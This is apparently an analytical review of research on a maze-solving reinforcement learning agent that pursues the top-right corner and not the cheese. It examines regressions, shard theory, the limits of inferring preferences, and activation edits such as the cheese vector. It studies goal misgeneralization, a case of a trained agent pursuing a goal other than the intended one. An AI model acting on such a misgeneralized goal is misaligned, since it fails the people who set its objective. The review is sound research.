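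The repetition may have failed by chance. In the first batch, the 0.7-point loss is about 37 of 5,239 mazes. If the models with and without Euclidean distance made different predictions in 4% of mazes, chance alone would move the measured loss by about 0.3 points in each batch, and a gap of 0.7 points between two batches would not be very unusual. The average loss across the two batches would then be 0.35 points with a standard error of about 0.2, which is weak evidence of an effect. The coefficient in the second batch would be much more informative than the accuracy, but neither account includes it.

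The two accounts also differ in confidence. In the post, Grietzer and Turner are very confident about the influence of path distance and of the cheese's distance from the corner, but only weakly believe that Euclidean distance to the cheese has its own influence. Turner would not have made that last influence a headline result of the first post if he were rewriting it. Six months later, the main text of Mini and colleagues' paper presents it as an indication that being visually close to cheese activates the network's pursuit of cheese. The paper's appendix is more cautious, and I would go by the appendix.

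### The fourth feature may not be an artefact

In the first post's four-feature model, the Euclidean distance from the decision square to the top-right 5×5 region had a positive coefficient. Turner and colleagues had expected the mouse to be less likely to go to the cheese when this distance was large, because the situation would be less like those in which it had earned reward for doing so. Used on its own, the feature had a negative coefficient. They guessed that the positive one came from using too simple a statistical model.

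Grietzer and Turner later dropped the feature as an artefact. They found that adding almost any fourth feature to the main three raised the accuracy, but adding several did not raise it by the sum of their separate gains. The new feature's coefficient also often had the opposite sign from when the feature was used alone. The two researchers could not think of an intuitive mechanism for these effects.

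I think we should expect a positive coefficient on the distance from the decision square to the corner, because the mouse has to choose between two branches. A mouse drawn to both the cheese and the corner has less reason to take the corner branch when the corner is far away, so it should be more likely to go to the cheese.

The geometry of the mazes supports this reading. Since there are no loops, the only path from the cheese to the corner goes through the decision square. If d stands for path distance, then

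d(cheese, corner) = d(decision square, cheese) + d(decision square, corner).

Once a model includes the path from the decision square to the cheese, adding the path from the cheese to the corner gives it the same information as adding the path from the decision square to the corner. The puzzling coefficient of +1.142 in the six-feature table therefore means that, with the distance to the cheese held fixed, the mouse is more likely to choose the cheese when it would have to walk farther to the corner.

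The same identity would explain why the gains did not add up. When Grietzer and Turner added the path distance from the cheese to the corner to their three features, its coefficient was +1.099 and accuracy rose to 84.1%. They then added the Euclidean distance from the decision square to the 5×5 region, which got a coefficient of +1.239. The path distance's coefficient fell to +0.038, and accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. Both features seem to stand in for a single influence, the distance between the decision square and the top right.

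Its negative sign in isolation probably arises because decision squares far from the top right tend to go with cheese that is also far from that corner, which lowers the chance of reaching the cheese. In a model that omits the cheese's own position, the decision square's coefficient would include this effect.

If this is right, the sign-flip test excluded a real influence. The test is good at identifying coefficients that don't depend on which other features are in the regression, but a real cause's coefficient can change sign when the regression accounts for another feature that had been masking its effect. The excluded feature, the path distance from the cheese to the corner, also adds more accuracy than either distance from the decision square to the cheese. Including it gains 1.7 points, while dropping one of the other two loses 0.5 or 0.7 points.

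None of this proves that the distance to the corner is a cause, because maze size or a curved relationship could produce the same coefficient. An experimenter could settle this fairly easily by lengthening the path from the decision square to the corner, leaving the cheese and its branch unchanged, and checking whether the first-move probability rises.

### The same distances in thirteen networks

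In Mini and colleagues' comparison of thirteen networks, only two of the three distances have negative coefficients in every network. The third, the Euclidean distance from the decision square to the cheese, has a coefficient of exactly zero in three networks (those trained with 3×3, 11×11 and 12×12 regions) and +0.150 in the 14×14 network. Its coefficient is between −0.04 and −0.12 in three others, and −0.2 or below in the remaining six.

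Those networks may still use straight-line distance, even though its fitted coefficient was zero. Each fit used only about 550 mazes, so the standard errors are about 0.3, roughly three times those in the main analysis. The L1 penalty also tends to set one of two overlapping coefficients to zero when their effects are hard to tell apart in the data.

The 5×5 maze agent itself appears in both analyses, so it shows how far the smaller sample can be trusted:

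| Distance from decision square to cheese | About 550 mazes | 5,239 mazes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Path | −0.348 | −0.577 |
| Euclidean | −0.745 | −0.516 |
| Sum | −1.093 | −1.093 |

In the smaller sample, Euclidean distance looks twice as important as path distance, while in the larger one path distance is slightly ahead. The two importances add up to the same total in both samples. The exact match must be luck, but correlated features do tend to produce a stable total whose division between them varies from sample to sample.

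Across the thirteen networks, the Euclidean coefficients average −0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.27. Sampling error would produce about that much variation even if every network had the same underlying coefficient. The standard error of the average is about 0.08, which suggests a weak negative association. Combining the networks does not show whether the association is causal, since the same unmeasured features could affect all of them.

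*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* provides outside evidence that the cheese's position relative to the top right matters. In the 5×5 agent, many channels in the last convolutional layer indicated the way to the cheese when it was in the top-right 5×5 squares, but often indicated the way to the top right when the cheese was elsewhere.

### Moving walls by hand

Edits avoid the problem of correlated features because the experimenter decides which distance changes. Grietzer and Turner redrew walls in large mazes so that the mouse had to take more steps from the decision square to the cheese. The squares stayed where they were, so all the Euclidean distances were unchanged. They report that this reliably lowered the probability of a first move towards the cheese. In the pair of mazes that Mini and colleagues publish, the longer path makes the agent far less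 likely to pursue the cheese.

This is better evidence than any of the regressions that path distance is a cause. Because the researchers looked at the first move, the result can't come from longer paths giving the agent more chances to slip. They saw similar results with edits that changed the cheese's distance from the corner, and Turner and colleagues' two example detours also support this conclusion.

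But neither account gives the number of edits, the size of the change, or a rule for choosing the mazes. The researchers describe their experience as extensive but non-rigorous. Someone who edits mazes by hand, watches the arrows change, and keeps the clearest examples could easily overestimate how reliable an effect is. Redrawing walls can also add dead ends or change the squares next to the decision square, and a convolutional network might respond to either.

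The researchers had only limited experience with edits to the Euclidean distance to the cheese, and the results were mixed. They found these edits harder to produce. An experimenter can lengthen a path just by changing walls, but to change a Euclidean distance she has to move the cheese or the decision square. Moving the cheese usually also changes its path distance and its distance from the corner, which has the strongest effect of the three. To keep the distance from the corner fixed, she has to keep the cheese on a circle around the corner, and few grid squares lie on any one circle. She then has to find or build a path of the same length to the new position.

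### A matched test

A program could find suitable pairs of squares without changing any walls. Procgen can generate as many mazes as the experimenter wants, and some will contain two open squares that differ in only one of the three distances. Both squares must have the same decision square and lie on the same branch, so that the first step towards the cheese is the same. The experimenter would put the cheese on each square in turn and record the first-move probabilities at the decision square.

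These invented pairs are examples of what the program would search for. The decision square is 10 squares to the left of the corner and 10 below it. The cheese positions are also given as squares to the left of the corner and below it.

| Distance to test | Two cheese positions (left, below) | Path from decision square | Straight line from decision square | Straight line from corner |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
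| Decision square to cheese, Euclidean | (10, 0) and (8, 6) | 14 and 14 | 10 and 4.5 | 10 and 10 |
| Decision square to cheese, path | (8, 6) and (6, 8) | 14 and 22 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 10 and 10 |
| Cheese to corner, Euclidean | (8, 6) and (12, 14) | 14 and 14 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 10 and 18.4 |

The first row is the comparison that the published work lacks. Both versions have the same walls, maze size, mouse position and path from the decision square to the corner. The cheese's place in the image still differs, however, and the network might respond more to cheese in the middle of the screen than to cheese at the top edge. The program should therefore also include mazes that reverse which cheese position is closer to the decision square. For example, a decision square 14 squares directly left of the corner is 4 squares from the cheese at (10, 0) and 8.5 from the cheese at (8, 6).

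The outcome could be the first-move probability divided by the total probability of stepping towards either the cheese or the corner, so that staying put doesn't count as indifference. Using one pair from each seed keeps the pairs independent.

The number of pairs depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, and on how much the difference varies from pair to pair, s. For a 90% chance of detecting δ at the usual 5% significance level, she needs about

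n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (s / δ)².

If s is 0.30 and δ is 0.05, that comes to 378 pairs. The value of s is a guess, which a pilot with 50 other mazes could replace. A δ of 5 percentage points is reasonable because the three-feature model predicts a somewhat larger effect. It predicts that placing the cheese one standard deviation closer in a straight line would raise an average maze's probability from 79% to about 87%.

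She should fix the matching rules, the number of pairs and how she will interpret the results before looking at them. If the 95% confidence interval for the average difference lies wholly above zero, with the nearer cheese scoring higher, straight-line closeness influences the agent's choice in these mazes. If the interval lies wholly between −0.05 and +0.05, any influence is too small to matter much. If the interval is wide and meets neither condition, she needs more pairs.

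## One discounted goal or several context-dependent goals

The effect of straight-line distance matters, even though the evidence for it is weak, because an agent with fixed preferences should have no use for that distance. Mini and colleagues conclude that the 5×5 maze agent has context-dependent goals, meaning that one policy contains several goals whose influence varies with the situation. In a simpler account, the agent assigns one fixed value to the cheese and another to the corner, and prefers to reach either one sooner. This account makes exact predictions about the agent's choice at a decision square.

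### Two fixed values and a discount factor

Let the cheese be worth C and the corner K, and suppose that reaching either one ends the run. If the cheese is a steps from the decision square and the corner is b steps from it, their discounted values are γᵃC and γᵇK. The agent goes for the cheese when γᵃC is larger, which happens when

a − b < ln(C / K) / ln(1 / γ).

Only the difference between the two path distances matters. With the Procgen agents' discount factor of 0.999, an agent that valued the cheese 1% more than the corner would walk up to 10 extra steps for it. An agent that valued the cheese twice as much would walk up to 693 extra steps, more than is possible even in a 25×25 maze, which has only 337 open squares. The 5×5 maze agent switches targets from maze to maze, so on this account it either values the two almost equally or discounts much more steeply than its training did.

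The real policy is probabilistic. One way to allow for this is to make the odds of each choice proportional to its discounted value raised to a power β, which is large for an agent that rarely errs. Then

ln(odds of cheese) = β ln(C / K) − β ln(1 / γ) × a + β ln(1 / γ) × b.

This is a logistic regression with two features, whose per-step coefficients are equal in size and opposite in sign. Once the regression includes both path distances, every straight-line distance should have a coefficient of zero.

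The assumption that either target ends the run matters, because in the game only the cheese does. An agent that knew this and wanted to visit the corner once could go there first and then come back for the cheese. With both targets 20 steps away, going to the corner and back would reduce the cheese's discounted value by only 4%, so the agent would head straight for the cheese only if the cheese were worth about 25 times as much as the corner. When the 5×5 maze agent missed the cheese, it evidently never came back for it, so a model in which the agent chooses one target or the other describes its behaviour better.

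### What the regressions support

As this account requires, the path distance to the cheese has a negative coefficient, and the path distance to the corner probably has a positive one once the regression includes the cheese's position. A reader of the first forum post had expected the positive coefficient, reasoning that if a longer path makes the mouse less likely to go to the cheese, it should also make the mouse less likely to go to the corner.

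It is still unknown whether the two coefficients are equal in size. In Grietzer and Turner's regression with the path length from the cheese to the corner as a fourth feature, they would be equal if the standard deviation across mazes of the path length from the decision square to the cheese were about 55% of that of the path length from the cheese to the corner. Neither account of the analysis gives these standard deviations.

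The account doesn't explain the effect of the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, because fixed values and discounting give that distance no role. In that same regression, which also includes both path distances, it is the strongest of the four predictors, with a coefficient of −2.181.

Turner and colleagues compare two mazes that are also hard to reconcile with fixed values. The mouse walks four steps off its route for cheese near the corner in one maze, but won't walk two for cheese near the start in the other. The corner should be farther away in the second maze. If so, both path distances favour the cheese more strongly there, and any values and discount factor that explain the four-step detour would also make the mouse take the two-step one. These are only two selected mazes, but the regression supports the same conclusion.

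### The argument for shards

Turner's team interpret the agent through shard theory, an account of how training forms goals. On this account, reward strengthens many separate influences on behaviour, called shards, and each is more active in situations like those where it earned reward. Grietzer and Turner picture the network's decisions as coalitions of such influences, whose voting power varies with the context. Their argument has five steps:

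1. An agent with fixed values for the cheese and the corner, and a discount factor, would respond only to path distances.
2. The maze agent also responds to straight-line distances.
3. A simple utility function, which assigns each outcome a fixed value for the agent to maximise, therefore can't describe it.
4. The distances that matter fit its training. Moves that were clearly aimed at the cheese earned reward when the cheese was close to both the mouse and the corner, so training tied the pursuit of cheese to closeness, in several senses of the word.
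5. A description in terms of shards is therefore more natural and compact than a utility function containing a strange mixture of distances.

They call this an underdeveloped hypothesis and the evidence suggestive.

The derivation above supports the claim about path distances, but the claim about straight-line distances combines two effects with different implications. The cheese's distance from the corner is part of the outcome. An agent could simply value cheese less the farther it is from the corner, so that

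C(D) = C₀ × e^(−λD),

where D is that distance and λ sets how quickly the value falls. This adds the term −βλD to the log odds and changes nothing else. Such an agent has an odd taste in cheese, but it still has a single utility function.

The effect of the mouse's straight-line distance from the cheese is harder to explain. That distance depends on where the mouse is standing and has no bearing on what it will get, so a fixed value for the cheese can't depend on it. The argument against utility functions therefore rests mostly on this effect, which no longer appeared in the accuracy figures for a second batch of mazes.

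### Past rewards and the advance prediction

The link to past rewards is plausible, but part of it needs checking. Grietzer and Turner believe that in almost all training mazes with a decision square, that square was inside the top-right 5×5 region, though they acknowledge that they didn't check this formally. A 25×25 maze has 312 possible openings between neighbouring cells, of which 168 (54%) are open. The 5×5 region contains nine cells with twelve possible openings between them, so we would expect six or seven to be open, but joining all nine cells within the region takes eight. In a fair share of large mazes, then, some cheese positions must have been reachable from the corner only by leaving the region.

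This may support the shard account of straight-line distance. If training included long walks to cheese that was close on the screen, closeness on the screen would have been associated with reward more reliably than a short path was.

Turner also argues that if training simply selected whatever earned the most reward, the 5×5 maze agent should always go to the cheese, because going to the corner often leaves the cheese uneaten. He infers that the network learned several goals, which don't each maximise reward. Another reader doubted that anyone holds the view Turner was criticising, since it implies that training would usually select a network that memorised its levels. A single rule, heading for the top right and taking the cheese when it is near, would earn nearly full reward in training. One could describe this as two goals or as one rule with a condition, and the training reward gives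 no reason to prefer either description.

A network also doesn't necessarily need a separate part for each target. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes another maze agent, which pursues several goals in sequence. When the agent switches targets, its network tends to reuse learned patterns instead of tracking each target in separate channels.

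The prediction about straight-line distance deserves some credit because it was not picked out of eleven features afterwards. Turner and colleagues say that shard reasoning led them to expect the effect, and that testing for it after controlling for path distance was the one behavioural experiment Turner proposed before the project began. However, they describe the expectation as private, and the same reasoning led them to predict the wrong sign for the decision square's distance from the top right.

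The table shows how a longer distance should affect the chance of choosing the cheese if the other distances stay the same.

| Distance | Fixed values and discounting | The team's shard reasoning | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision square to cheese, path | Lowers it | Lowers it | Lowers it |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | No effect | Lowers it | Lowers it, weak evidence |
| Cheese to corner, straight line | No effect | Lowers it | Lowers it, strong evidence |
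| Decision square to top right | Raises it (path only) | Lowers it | Probably raises it |

Shard reasoning better explains the effect of the cheese's position, while fixed values better explain the effect of the corner's. A shard theorist could explain the positive sign by adding that the corner shard also weakens with distance. That is reasonable, but it shows how much the theory can be adjusted to fit results until someone specifies the shards and what activates them.

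People can also expect straight-line distances to matter for other reasons. Before publishing their results, the team invited predictions in a questionnaire. One reader predicted that the pixel distance between the cheese and its old region would strongly influence whether the mouse went to the cheese, and guessed that convolutional filters detecting particular offsets pushed the mouse towards the corner. The same reader gave a 60% chance to several contextually activated goals, 10% to a single objective that the network plans for, and 30% to something weirder.

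### A utility function that fits the strong effects

Grietzer and Turner also propose a rival explanation, in which the agent gets some value on every turn from being near the corner, and a fixed bonus if it shares a square with the cheese. They suppose that it discounts the future and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the level. Training would not have corrected that mistake, because the agent had no further reward to lose once it had the cheese.

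Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mouse gets 10/(1 + D) each turn for being near the corner, where D is its straight-line distance from the corner, plus a bonus of 8.5 if it is on the cheese. A mouse that stays in the corner gets 10 per turn. If the cheese is 4 squares from the corner, a mouse on the cheese gets 2 + 8.5 = 10.5 per turn, so it does better there than in the corner. If the cheese is 9 squares away, the mouse would get only 1 + 8.5 = 9.5 there, so it prefers the corner. Discounting then makes either place less attractive if the walk to it is long.

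This one function accounts for both effects that the two researchers trust most, the cheese's distance from the corner and the path distance to the cheese. With steep discounting, it might also explain why the mouse sometimes settles short of the corner, as in seed 0. A dead end can be close to the corner in a straight line but far from it by path, so a mouse there would have to move away from the corner now to get closer later.

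The function does not directly include the straight-line distance between the mouse and the cheese, though the route to the cheese may pass closer to the corner in some mazes than in others. Grietzer and Turner doubt that detailed calculation would support functions like this one, but they did not do the calculation. The calculation would involve fitting the bonus, the discount factor and the value of nearness to the first-move probabilities in some mazes, then comparing the predictions for other mazes with those of the three-feature regression.

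### Trouble finding the way to distant cheese

The mouse may also want the cheese equally in every maze but be worse at working out the route when the cheese is far away.

The network's design makes this credible. Each convolutional layer combines information only from neighbouring parts of the image, and no layer connects all parts directly until the very end. Turner and colleagues calculate that about halfway through the network, where each channel is a 16×16 grid, cheese in the middle of the image can have affected only 100 of the 256 positions. That is a spread of roughly eight maze squares in each direction. If information about the mouse spreads equally far, no position at that stage could combine information about the mouse and the cheese when they are more than about 15 squares apart. The later layers would then have less opportunity to compute a route to distant cheese, and without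 one, the mouse might default to heading for the top right.

A similar explanation might account for the effect of the cheese's distance from the corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* suggests that the channels which wrongly point to the top right may not be robust to unfamiliar mazes. They could have learned to find the way to cheese only in one part of the image.

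Adding side branches to the route to the cheese, while keeping all the distances and the squares around the decision square unchanged, could help separate skill from motive. If the mouse has trouble finding its way, the extra branches should lower the first-move probability, especially when the cheese is far away. If distance only weakens the mouse's interest, the branches should make little difference.

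Turner distinguishes less sharply between belief and motivation. A reader asked him why a channel that tracks the cheese should count as part of the mouse's motivation, when it could encode a belief about where the cheese is. He replied that changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is would be part of changing its cheese-seeking motivation, because any motivation must eventually reduce to non-motivational operations. He may be right about the mechanism, but the distinction still affects predictions, because a mouse that merely couldn't find distant cheese would go to it if someone made the route easier.

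### Dynamic inconsistency

Grietzer and Turner weakly suspect that the agent is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that its preference between the cheese and the corner changes as it moves, for reasons that a fixed set of values can't explain. An agent with fixed values and a constant discount factor is consistent. After m steps from the decision square towards the corner, it compares

γ^(a+m) × C with γ^(b−m) × K.

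Each step towards the corner multiplies the cheese's relative value by γ², so the corner becomes more attractive as the mouse approaches it. Barring accidents, a mouse that turned towards the corner would never turn back.

The regressions can't test whether the cheese's value depends on its distance from the decision square, which stays fixed for the whole run, or on its distance from the mouse, which changes as the mouse moves. In the first case the agent could be perfectly consistent, while in the second its preference may change at every step. The regressions use only one decision square per maze, and the two distances are equal when the mouse is there, so both possibilities predict the same choice.

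The arrow maps are more informative, but fixed values can also produce arrows that lead to the cheese from nearby and towards the top right from elsewhere, because moving into the cheese's branch brings the mouse closer to the cheese but farther from the corner.

Better evidence would come from mazes where the route to the corner passes close to the cheese on the other side of a wall. For example, the mouse might be 12 steps past the decision square and only 2 squares from the cheese in a straight line, but have to walk back all 12 steps and enter the other branch to reach it. The experimenter would place the mouse on each square of the corner branch and record the probability of stepping back as a share of the total probability of stepping back or forward. With fixed values, this share should fall steadily along the branch. If straight-line closeness activates the pursuit of cheese, the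 share should rise near the cheese and then fall again.

To rule out the effect of the local wall pattern, a researcher would repeat the measurements with the cheese removed and subtract these results from the originals. The arrow maps already contain the necessary probabilities for any maze someone draws, but neither Mini and colleagues nor Grietzer and Turner report such a comparison. They don't expect any reasonable utility function to describe the agent perfectly, and ask instead which kind of description approximates it best.

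### Would a stronger learner simply find the cheese?

A commenter on Grietzer and Turner's post objected that this network was too weak to reveal much about smarter agents. The commenter argued that as performance improves, "it is trying to get the cheese" will become a simpler and more accurate description than shards. The commenter proposed testing this with DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and uses that model to train its policy. The commenter expected DreamerV3 to learn the training mazes faster and then find the cheese much more often in the test mazes, perhaps always.

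Turner replied that the network was already strong enough for its task. Langosco's networks trained until they got the cheese in nearly every level, and a version with a quarter as many channels per layer also learned to get it every time. Ulisse Mini had retrained networks with the same design and found similar behaviour. Even the network trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15×15 squares sometimes went to the corner. Turner also pointed out that an agent can consider consequences without searching for the best way to achieve one fixed objective.

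The commenter also expected slightly more varied training to be enough. The training cheese could appear in two corners of the maze, or on 25 fixed squares scattered across it, which would keep the number of possible positions the same. The two made these predictions:

| Test | Commenter | Turner |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 gets the cheese in over 90% of test mazes | Even odds | Would be somewhat surprised |
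| DreamerV3 gets it in over 99% | 20% | Would be very surprised |
| Training cheese in the top-right and bottom-right corners | Success well above 69% | Failed runs would end far to the right, high or low |
| Training cheese on 25 scattered squares | Nearly always finds the cheese | Good chance of an agent closer to wanting cheese anywhere |

They disagree less than the exchange suggests, since both allow that DreamerV3 could do better than the existing agent. The bet also needs to specify the test mazes, because the 69% that the commenter wanted DreamerV3 to beat applies only to mazes with a decision square. If the 5×5 maze agent reached the cheese in all the mazes that the later analysis discarded, its success rate over the full 10,000 would be about 85%. A score of 90% would then be a small improvement across all mazes but a large one in mazes with a decision square.

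The commenter offered to bet on the result or put up a small bounty for anyone who ran the test, and noted that the code for both DreamerV3 and the maze was available. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published the DreamerV3 test or either variation in training. The commenter also made a smaller prediction, guessing that the 15×15 network would reach the cheese in over 95% of mazes. Turner pointed to the original paper's results and called it a nice prediction.

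The closest later evidence on training variety, from Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner game, partly supports each side. Ordinary training taught the agent to pursue the cheese when a modest share of levels placed it anywhere in the maze, but not when the extra positions were all near the corner. Variety seems to help if it breaks the link between the cheese and the corner, as placing the cheese on scattered squares would.

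A perfect score for DreamerV3 would show that the 5×5 maze agent's mixture of goals depends on the learning method, which would limit how far one could generalise from that agent. It still wouldn't show that the agent has a single goal. Turner thought the test would provide little evidence for or against shard theory in large language models, because much of those models' strength comes from more data and parameters, and they are often trained with PPO or a variant of it.

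### Why the policy alone can't settle the question

Even a complete record of the agent's behaviour would leave the choice between motive and skill open. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π. A pair of the two explains the agent if

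p(R) = π.

They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner satisfies this equation. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. They had human preferences in mind, but the result applies equally to the mouse. Here are three explanations that fit the same behaviour:

- It wants both the cheese and the corner, to degrees that depend on the maze, and it plans well.
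- It wants only the cheese, and plans badly when the cheese is far from the corner.
- It wants to avoid the cheese, and its planner systematically gets things backwards.

New levels can't settle whether an agent has one discounted goal or several context-dependent goals. They help when two reward functions predict different choices under the same planner, but here the planner can change along with the reward function. Even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, the ambiguity remains.

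Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't resolve the ambiguity either. "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" measures the simplicity of a planner and reward function pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Since any valid pair generates the policy, it can't be much simpler than the policy. But some absurd pairs are almost as simple. One combines a reward of 1 for whatever action the policy takes, and 0 for any other, with a planner that always picks the action with the largest immediate reward. Another reverses both the reward function and the planner, which takes only a few extra symbols. The paper also argues, less formally, that the explanation a person would find reasonable is more complex than these, because it has to include detailed judgements about which actions were mistakes.

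An approximate explanation of the maze agent avoids some of this. "The agent wants the corner, and also cheese near it" is far shorter than a copy of a network with 3.5 million parameters, and it predicts many of the agent's choices. But the reversed explanation is still a problem, because it predicts exactly the same choices and is nearly as short.

Behaviour alone can't rule that explanation out, so we need further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The usual one is that the agent mostly chooses well and makes random mistakes, as in the formula with β above. This assumption rules out the backwards mouse, and the mouse's success in training supports the assumption. It could still mislead us in the test mazes, where a mouse that wants distant cheese but consistently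 fails to find it would appear not to want it.

A more specific assumption is that the mouse navigates equally well wherever the cheese is. An experimenter could then measure its skill with cheese in the training region, where it almost always goes for the cheese even when the walk is long, and use that measurement to interpret its choices elsewhere. But under the perceptual explanation, the mouse's skill varies with the cheese's location, so the experimenter would need separate evidence that it doesn't.

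Looking at how the agent reaches its decisions can supply such evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls in a poker game with a very strong hand. She may want to win the money and have judged from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. She calls in both cases, but a program that computes her chances from the cards and calls when they are good has different code from one that estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are poor. Comparing the code helps only if the part labelled as a card estimate really estimates cards. The maze network's channels are unlabelled, so researchers have to find out by experiment what each one does.

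## What internal analysis adds to behavioural evidence

When the 5×5 maze agent ignores a distant piece of cheese, its network may not have represented the cheese's position, or it may have represented the position but still sent the mouse elsewhere. The mouse makes the same moves in both cases, so Mini and colleagues looked for activations that encode the cheese's position, then changed them to see whether the mouse's path changed. Langosco and colleagues had earlier compared the CoinRun agent's critic with its actor, since the two could have learned different goals from the same training.

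### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The network processes the image in stages, and each stage produces a stack of grids called channels. The numbers in these grids are called activations. About halfway through the network, there are 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 activations in all. Each activation corresponds to a patch of the game grid about one and a half squares wide.

Turner and colleagues describe how Grietzer found the first useful channel by looking through those that changed when the researchers removed the cheese. Channel 55 had positive values at the cheese and slightly negative values elsewhere, and the positive values followed the cheese when it was moved. The researchers found ten more channels like this by eye.

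The network's activations encode the cheese's position, but the network might not use this information. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, a 2024 paper on an agent for a box-pushing puzzle, points out that reading information from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. To show that, an experimenter has to change the activations and check that the behaviour changes to match.

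Grietzer set channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes. This reliably weakened the mouse's pursuit of cheese, but only slightly, and he noticed no other effects. The effect may have been small because the other ten channels still carried the cheese's position.

### Swapping activations between mazes

A stricter test, called resampling, replaces the activations of all eleven channels with values from another maze:

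1. Run the network on a second maze and record the eleven channels.
2. Run it on the original maze, but put the recorded values into those channels halfway through.
3. Let the rest of the network finish as usual, and compare the action probabilities with the original ones.

If the channels carry only the cheese's position, replacing their values with those from a maze with cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behaviour, however different the walls are. Using values from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if its own cheese had moved there.

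Mini and colleagues did this at the decision squares of 200 mazes. The most probable action changed in 40% of cases when the second maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Such a large gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the cheese information in these channels affects the choice. The channels also carry something else that affects it, since the action sometimes changed even when the cheese was in the same place.

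The mouse's preferred action should stay the same if both cheese positions are down the same branch, or if it would head for the corner either way, so the 60% of cases without a change aren't necessarily evidence against the channels. Moving the real cheese to the same positions would show how many changes to expect. If that changed the preferred action in 45% of mazes, the eleven channels would account for most of the cheese's influence on the choice, but if it changed the action in 80%, they would account for only about half.

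The effect looks weaker over whole mazes. The researchers also measured the average change in action probabilities on every free square of 30 mazes, and repeated the test with eleven other randomly chosen channels.

| What changed | Cheese in the same place | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---:|---:|
| Preferred action at the decision square, cheese-tracking channels | 11% | 40% |
| Average action probabilities over the maze, cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
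| Average action probabilities over the maze, random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position made little difference for the random channels. It mattered more for the cheese-tracking channels, but about 70% of the change occurred even when the cheese was in the same place. If these channels depended only on the cheese's position, there would have been no change in that case. The cheese-tracking channels also disturbed behaviour more than the random channels did.

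Turner and colleagues suspect they picked channels with unusually large effects on the mouse's actions. Turner had expected somewhat stronger results if the hypothesis were true.

However, these small percentages can hide large local changes. In a maze with 150 free squares, a change of 95 percentage points on two squares would produce an average change across the maze of about 1.27 percentage points. If one of the two were the decision square, the mouse could end up at a different target. The whole-maze average is therefore a poor measure of how much the channels affect the choice, though it shows that they carry information beyond the cheese's position.

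### Activation edits and moved cheese

If the channels carry the cheese's location to the rest of the network, editing them should be able to send the mouse to a place with no cheese. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a strength they had tuned by hand on one maze. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze, even past real cheese. The edit worked best for targets towards the top right. One of the researchers estimated offhand that editing about eleven activations would succeed around 50% of the time for targets in the top left and 14% for those in the bottom right.

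To measure this, the researchers removed the cheese and targeted each square of a maze in turn. They scored each attempt by its normalised path probability, the typical probability of a correct step on the way to the target. In 13×13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 over all squares when they edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels more weakly.

Neither figure shows that the mouse usually reached its target. If every step of a 10-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk it without a wrong or wasted step only 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% of the time if the probability were 0.695. The average could also combine squares the mouse reaches easily with others it hardly ever reaches. The score did fall as the target got farther from the path to the corner. Targets near that path would score well without any edit, so the researchers also compared the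 scores with those of the unedited network. On average, the edits raised the score at every distance from the path.

They then put real cheese on each target square without editing the network. This worked better than any of their activation edits. If cheese attracted the mouse only through the eleven channels, the edits should have worked about as well, so the researchers concluded that the network contains other cheese-seeking mechanisms they hadn't found.

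Level edits are useful in internal analysis because moving the cheese affects every part of the network that responds to it, including any that nobody has identified. The edit therefore shows how large an effect the internal account has to explain. Without that comparison, the researchers could easily have mistaken a striking demonstration with one activation for a nearly complete explanation.

The shortfall might also arise because the edit imitates cheese too crudely, even if the eleven channels are sufficient. Real cheese produces a whole pattern of values in each channel, while the edit changes only one value per channel and uses the same strength everywhere. To check, an experimenter could record all eleven channels with cheese on the target square, remove the cheese, and put the recorded values back. If the mouse went there as readily as it goes to real cheese, the eleven channels would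 be sufficient. Otherwise, some of the influence would have to pass through the other 117.

### The cheese vector

Another edit doesn't require anyone to identify the right channels. Mini and colleagues ran the network twice with the mouse at the start of a maze, once with the cheese and once without, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They call the difference the cheese vector:

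cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese.

They then subtracted this vector from the network's activations as the mouse moved through the maze. Across 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability that the mouse's first move from the decision square was towards the cheese. Turner and colleagues report that the few increases in this probability were tiny.

This result is guaranteed at the starting square. Suppose a network has two activations, which are (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it. The cheese vector is the difference, (1, 1), so subtracting it from (1, 3) gives exactly the activations for the maze without cheese. Once the mouse moves, the activations change, so the result is no longer guaranteed. The subtraction cancels the effect of the cheese at another square only if the cheese contributes roughly the same values there. Its success at other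 squares therefore suggests that this stage of the network represents the cheese in much the same way wherever the mouse is.

The vector also worked in other mazes where the cheese was within about two squares of the original position. For example, the one from seed 0 worked in seed 795, which has cheese in the same place, but did nothing in seed 3. Random numbers of a similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the cheese vector wasn't merely disrupting the network.

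Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at one location. This would also explain why adding the vector had almost no effect, because a network that already detects the cheese gains little from a stronger signal. Subtracting the vector produced the same behaviour as removing the cheese in seeds 0 and 12 but not in seed 7, so this explanation is only approximate.

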